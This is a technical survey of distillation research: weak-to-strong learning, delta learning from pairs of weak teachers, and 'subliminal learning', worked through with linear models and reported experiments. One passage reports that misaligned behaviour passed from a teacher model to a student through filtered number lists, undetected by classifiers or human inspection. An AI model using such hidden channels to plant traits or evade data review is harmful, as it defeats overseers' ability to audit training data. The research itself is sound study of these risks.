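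Ildiz and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer image network on the predictions of three small networks with three layers each. The student beat its teacher every time, but never did as well as the same network trained on correct labels. They attribute the shortfall to the small networks' failure to drop the right features. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

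### Preference pairs from two weak teachers

All of these students try to match their teacher's answers. A student trained on preferences can instead learn from the difference between two teachers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training a model to prefer a weak model's answers to those of an even weaker one can make it better than both.

Their proof uses yes-or-no questions with isotropic Gaussian inputs, and the correct answer is yes when w_*·x is positive. The chosen answer always comes from the better teacher and the rejected answer from the worse one, even on questions that the worse one gets right. Training raises the log probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. If they disagree, its weights move by a step proportional to x, towards the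 chosen answer. The average step over all questions is proportional to

u_c − u_r,

where u_c and u_r are the two teachers' weight vectors scaled to length one.

A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the true weights. Let a_c and a_r be the cosines of this angle for the chosen and rejected teachers. The average step has a component of a_c − a_r along the true weights, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one. This holds however bad both teachers are, because their shared errors cancel in the subtraction.

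The step also has a component at right angles to the truth, which can do harm. Let a₀ be the student's own cosine, and let e₀, e_c and e_r be the parts of the three unit vectors perpendicular to the truth. The student's accuracy starts to rise if

(a_c − a_r)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ e₀·(e_c − e_r).

The condition fails when the chosen teacher shares the student's errors much more than the rejected one does. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of random teacher pairs satisfy the condition when the student has 80 per cent accuracy and the teachers have 70 and 60 per cent.

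Satisfying the condition guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. If the errors of all three models in this example are unrelated, the best stopping point gives the student an accuracy of only about 80.2 per cent. With much longer training, its weights would line up with u_c − u_r, and its accuracy would fall to 57 per cent. The starting weights therefore act as the prior, and the length of training determines how far the student moves from them.

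Related teachers are far more useful than random ones. If both teachers err in the same perpendicular direction but to different degrees, subtracting one's weights from the other's cancels most of the error. The difference alone then gives 85 per cent accuracy, better than the student or either teacher, and combining it with the student's own weights gives about 87 per cent. Two sizes of the same model family may be closer to this case than to random teachers.

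The guarantee that the average step points towards the truth depends on equal variances. In general, the step weights each direction by its variance. Suppose again that half of the directions have variance 1.8 and half 0.2, and measure each cosine after whitening, so that it still determines accuracy. If the better teacher's cosine of 0.6 comes from 0.1 in the strong directions and 0.5 in the weak ones, and the worse teacher's 0.5 comes from 0.2 and 0.3, the step's component along the truth is

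1.8 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.14.

Preferring the better teacher then tends to make the student worse, because it learns mostly from the directions in which that teacher is behind.

### Delta learning in language models

Geng and colleagues first test the hypothesis by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. Using pairs in which both answers had three headings hardly changed the number, and reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1. The model could learn from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. The result resembles the overshoot of the fixed-variance DPO student.

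In another test, the student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When it learned to prefer the smaller model's answers instead, its score fell to 63.2. In the linear model, moving away from a weaker model helps only if the student and the weaker model share enough errors. If their accuracies are 80 and 70 per cent, the correlation between their errors must exceed 0.53. Otherwise, the student mostly moves away from what the weaker model has right. The small gain is consistent with the two Llama models sharing many errors, though the experiment did not measure whether they do.

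The main experiment starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained only to imitate good answers. The finished model, Tülu 3, was made by training it further with DPO on 271,000 prompts. The preference pairs for that stage came from models of up to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts, but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one in the same family, and used no judge. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and following instructions.

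| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Several models | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs match Tülu 3's own, and generating their answers takes only about 6 per cent as much computation. Their lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much, and most of it comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The same recipe scored 55.0 when applied to a different 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, compared with 54.8 for that model's original pairs.

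The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the student starts at 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The Llama pairs give cleaner evidence because the Llama model that wrote the chosen answers is no better than the student on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. It scores 75.7 and the student starts at 76.0, yet training on its pairs raised the student to 81.5.

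Geng and colleagues tested how the size of the difference matters by building 21 data sets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models, and having GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the gap in ratings grew, until the gap reached about 0.55 points and the improvement levelled off. The linear model predicts the rise, because the useful part of the step is a_c − a_r, but it does not predict the plateau.

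The student became worse than it was at the start when the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones came from either the 32- or the 14-billion-parameter model. During training, the student's probabilities for both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when even the rejected answers are much better than the student's own, because training then discourages good behaviour. Using better teachers for both answers can therefore hurt the student, even though the 72-billion-parameter model gives the best results when the student simply imitates its answers.

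## What a student learns from answers on unrelated inputs

In the linear model, a teacher's answers on one topic can determine the student's answers on another, because both depend on the same weights. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reports a similar effect in language models. After a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, a second model fine-tuned on those lists acquired the same preference.

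### The number experiment

Cloud and colleagues made the teacher by instructing a language model, in its system prompt, to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers discarded every output that broke a strict number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the system prompt. This student chose owls much more often when asked questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

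The researchers compared the student with the original model and with a control student, fine-tuned on numbers that the original model had written without the system prompt. They needed the control because training on any numbers may change a model's answers about animals. The effect also appeared for other animals, for trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither language-model classifiers nor inspection by hand reliably found the trait in the data.

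The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano influenced another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, which Cloud and colleagues explain by saying that the two models probably share a checkpoint (a saved stage of training).

### Three weights

Suppose inputs have three features. The first two describe number prompts, and the third is present in questions about favourite animals. The base model has weights (1, 1, 0) and the teacher has weights (1, 1, 1), where the third weight represents a preference for owls.

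The training inputs are (1, 0, 0.1), (0, 1, 0.1) and (1, 1, −0.1), which barely involve the third feature. Without the constant factor 1/√3, the teacher's noiseless scores are 1.1, 1.1 and 1.9, while the base model's are 1, 1 and 2. Only the weights (1, 1, 1) fit the teacher's scores, so the student learns the whole preference from three number prompts. This is the earlier noiseless case, in which d random isotropic inputs determine all d weights.

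Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, also prove this for a linear classifier trained on its teacher's exact probabilities. If the student starts at zero and has fewer than d training inputs, it learns only the projection of the teacher's weight vector onto the span of those inputs, because each gradient step is a linear combination of them.

When scores are noisy, a student needs many more examples to learn the weights of features that hardly vary. Suppose the number features have variance 1, the owl feature has variance 0.01 and the noise has variance 0.25, and the student's prior has variance 1 and is centred at the base model's weights. After 75 examples, the student recovers 99 per cent of any change the teacher made to the number weights, but only about half of the change to the owl weight. It needs about 675 examples to recover 90 per cent of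 the change to the owl weight.

Correlated features give an intermediate result. Suppose the third feature always equals half the first, so the inputs span only the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). On the input (2, 0, 1), the teacher's score is 1 higher than the base model's. A student that starts from the base model closes this gap with the smallest change in its weights and ends with weights (1.4, 1, 0.2). It acquires a fifth of the preference, however many examples it sees.

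The student can also acquire more of a related trait than of the teacher's own. Suppose the related trait is 0.6 times the first weight plus 0.8 times the third. The student's score on it rises by 0.4, compared with 0.2 for owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, among 30 colours in a Qwen model, related colours formed clusters and transfer to another colour could exceed transfer to the teacher's own. It is also unclear whether such students acquire a preference for owls or only a general tendency to bring them up. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies whose teachers all favour the trait cannot tell the two apart.

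### What a shared starting point changes

The next table uses the same correlated inputs but varies the student's starting weights, which act as the centre of its prior. It shows the student's final owl weight after training on the owl teacher's scores or, as a control, the base model's scores.

| Student's starting weights | Trained on the owl teacher | Trained on the base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
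| (1, 1, 0), shared with the teacher | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (3, 1, 0) | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Without a control, a different starting point can make the student seem to acquire too much of the preference or even its opposite. The difference between the student and its control, however, is the same for every starting point. Let P be the projection onto the span of the inputs, w₀ the base weights, w_T the teacher's weights and Δ = w_T − w₀ the teacher's change. A student starting at w_s ends at w_s + P(w_T − w_s) and its control ends at w_s + P(w₀ − w_s), so the difference is PΔ. A different starting point therefore cannot by itself explain why transfer fails between base models.

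Different features can prevent the student from picking up the teacher's preference. Near its starting point, a neural network behaves like a linear model on the derivative features described earlier for preference training, and these features generally differ between networks with different starting weights. If the teacher's and student's features are unrelated, fitting the teacher's numbers changes the student in ways unrelated to the teacher's preference, so the student's preference for owls is as likely to fall as to rise.

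Cloud and colleagues prove that when the teacher and student networks start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst leaves it no further away. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) rederive this result from the linear approximation in *Learning Through Noise*. The student's first step is proportional to Σ̂Δ, where Σ̂ is now the second-moment matrix of the derivative features, and Δ·Σ̂Δ is never negative.

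This guarantee applies to the teacher's change as a whole, not to each trait in it. If the teacher had also lowered its first weight by 1, its score on (2, 0, 1) would be 1 below the base model's. The student's owl weight would then fall by 0.2, even though the teacher's rose by 1.

The linear model also explains which examples matter. If Δ·x is zero for every training input, the teacher's scores are the same as the base model's, and a student that starts from the base model learns nothing. This fits a finding by Schrodi and colleagues, cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, that transfer depends on a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would make different predictions, and that leaving those tokens out of training removes most of the transfer. Brockers and colleagues estimate that around 5 per cent of tokens are of this kind.

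### Hidden effects in preference data

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, apply a linear model to comparisons. They approximate the log probability of a response r to a prompt p, under a system prompt s, by

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(s)·φ(p, r).

The vector φ holds the features of the prompt and response, and ψ(s) acts as the weight vector, which depends on the system prompt s. Fine-tuning without a system prompt changes ψ(∅), the weights for an empty system prompt, and by assumption leaves φ fixed. Direct preference optimization then becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

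In this model, comparisons that never mention a trait can still shift the weights in the same direction as a system prompt for that trait would. Each comparison may be very weakly correlated with the trait, but consistent shifts add up in proportion to the number of comparisons, while random shifts add up only in proportion to its square root. Aden-Ali and colleagues find that training on preference data that never mentions an animal can make a language model mention that animal in answers about budgeting or teamwork.

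One test of the model compares how fine-tuning and the system prompt change a language model's preferences within 500 pairs of responses. When one OLMo model served as both teacher and student, the correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.47 to 0.57 for ten animals. With a Qwen teacher, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. The OLMo student mentioned the target animal in 29.9 per cent of its answers with the OLMo teacher and 3.2 per cent with the Qwen teacher.

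A correlation of 0.5 leaves about three quarters of the variance unexplained, so the linear account predicts the direction correctly but misses much of the detail. The argument that the two weight changes are correlated also assumes that the variance of the feature differences is equal, or at least not very unequal, across directions. If a few directions account for most of the variance, the two weight changes can agree on most response pairs and still differ in a low-variance direction that the trait depends on.

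Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that ordinary text has similar features in different models but random numbers do not. This would explain why hidden effects in natural preference data sometimes transfer between model families, while effects in number lists rarely do.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measures the average change v that the system prompt makes to the teacher's activations. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a direction closely aligned with v. Reversing the student's shift along its learned direction removes over half of the acquired behaviour. If v is removed from the teacher while it writes the numbers, its students acquire almost none of the trait.

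If the layers after the point where v is added were linear, adding v would change the score of token k by u_k·v, where u_k is the vector that converts activations into that token's score. This is the same as the three-weight example, with v as the teacher's change in weights and the number tokens' vectors u_k as the inputs. The student learns the projection of v onto the span of these vectors, and its score for "owl" changes if the vector for "owl" has a nonzero dot product with that projection. This calculation does not depend on what v means, and Blank and colleagues find that students also learn random steering vectors.

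With isotropic inputs, every trait would pass to the student in the same proportion, n/d on average. In language models, some traits don't pass at all. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in a Qwen model. For four of them, the animal's vector could not make the original model favour that animal, and the student did not acquire any of those four preferences.

A fixed shift in token scores should make some numbers more common whatever the prompt. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether these frequencies alone are enough for transfer. They drew numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies, which removed any dependence on the prompt or on earlier numbers. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. In the OLMo models, therefore, most of the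 signal lay in how numbers depend on the prompt and earlier numbers.

A single vector does not account for every trait. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on unrelated data learn to count letters or to predict the outputs of a random neural network. The best steering vector raised letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 48.8 per cent, while the best student reached 59.8 per cent. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* disputes the single-vector account even for simple traits. It reports that students of steered teachers imitate the steering vector but students of prompted teachers do not. A linear student can change its weights in many directions at once, so these results are evidence against the single-vector account but not against the linear model.

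*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests how the student's learning depends on the rank used in LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the maximum number of independent directions in the correction. The original Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it named them in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. Training all the weights directly had no clear effect. A fixed-feature model does not predict this rise and fall, partly because the model's output under LoRA is not linear in the two trained matrices.

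Nief and colleagues also find that the student's behaviour depends on its system prompt. The rank-32 student's figure fell from 50 to 13 per cent when they removed the default system prompt it had seen in training. The linear model is consistent with this, since a different system prompt changes the features of the question, but predicting the size of the drop requires measuring those features.

Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer that scales each parameter's updates separately. The one-step theorem applies to plain gradient descent on all the weights, though it allows the effect to be very small. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. The earlier failures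 may therefore be due to training settings or model size.

### Transfer without shared initial weights

Brockers and colleagues study small networks with two sets of outputs computed from the same hidden layer. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits with its class outputs, while its auxiliary outputs have no task. The student then learns to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs, on images of random noise. When student and teacher start from the same weights, the student learns to classify digits it has never seen. Even with a single auxiliary output, its accuracy reaches about 83 per cent if there are enough noise images.

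Transfer became weaker when the student had new random weights in its hidden layers and shared only the output weights with the teacher, but it recovered with enough auxiliary outputs. Transfer also worked when the student was a convolutional network, a different architecture from the teacher's. New random weights for the class outputs reduced accuracy to chance, and new weights for the auxiliary outputs removed most of the effect.

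This contradicts the fixed-feature model. Networks with unrelated hidden layers have unrelated features, which should prevent systematic transfer, but here the student's features change during training until they resemble the teacher's. Only the last step remains linear, where the shared class weights turn the values of the matched hidden layer into the right digits. The student can also fail to learn the teacher's features. Very wide students fit the noise images without matching the teacher on new ones, and with a very large final hidden layer, transfer breaks down even when the student and teacher share an initialization.

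Tang and colleagues test language models that differ in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They count the students whose preference for the target animal is higher than every control's.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
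| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every share is well above chance. Transfer therefore does not strictly require shared initial weights, but it is far stronger within one model. In linear terms, we would expect this if different models had weakly related features. The count alone does not establish that they do, because it would also rise if the teacher's numbers merely spread the students' preferences more widely in both directions.

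A preference transfers between models more consistently when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than from sampled numbers. In these experiments, the student wrote ordinary text that didn't mention the target animal, a bear, and the teacher supplied the probabilities. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the probabilities include those of animal names, so they carry direct information about the preference. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the training objective. Transfer within the same model then fell sharply but did not vanish, and almost none of the preference transferred from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.
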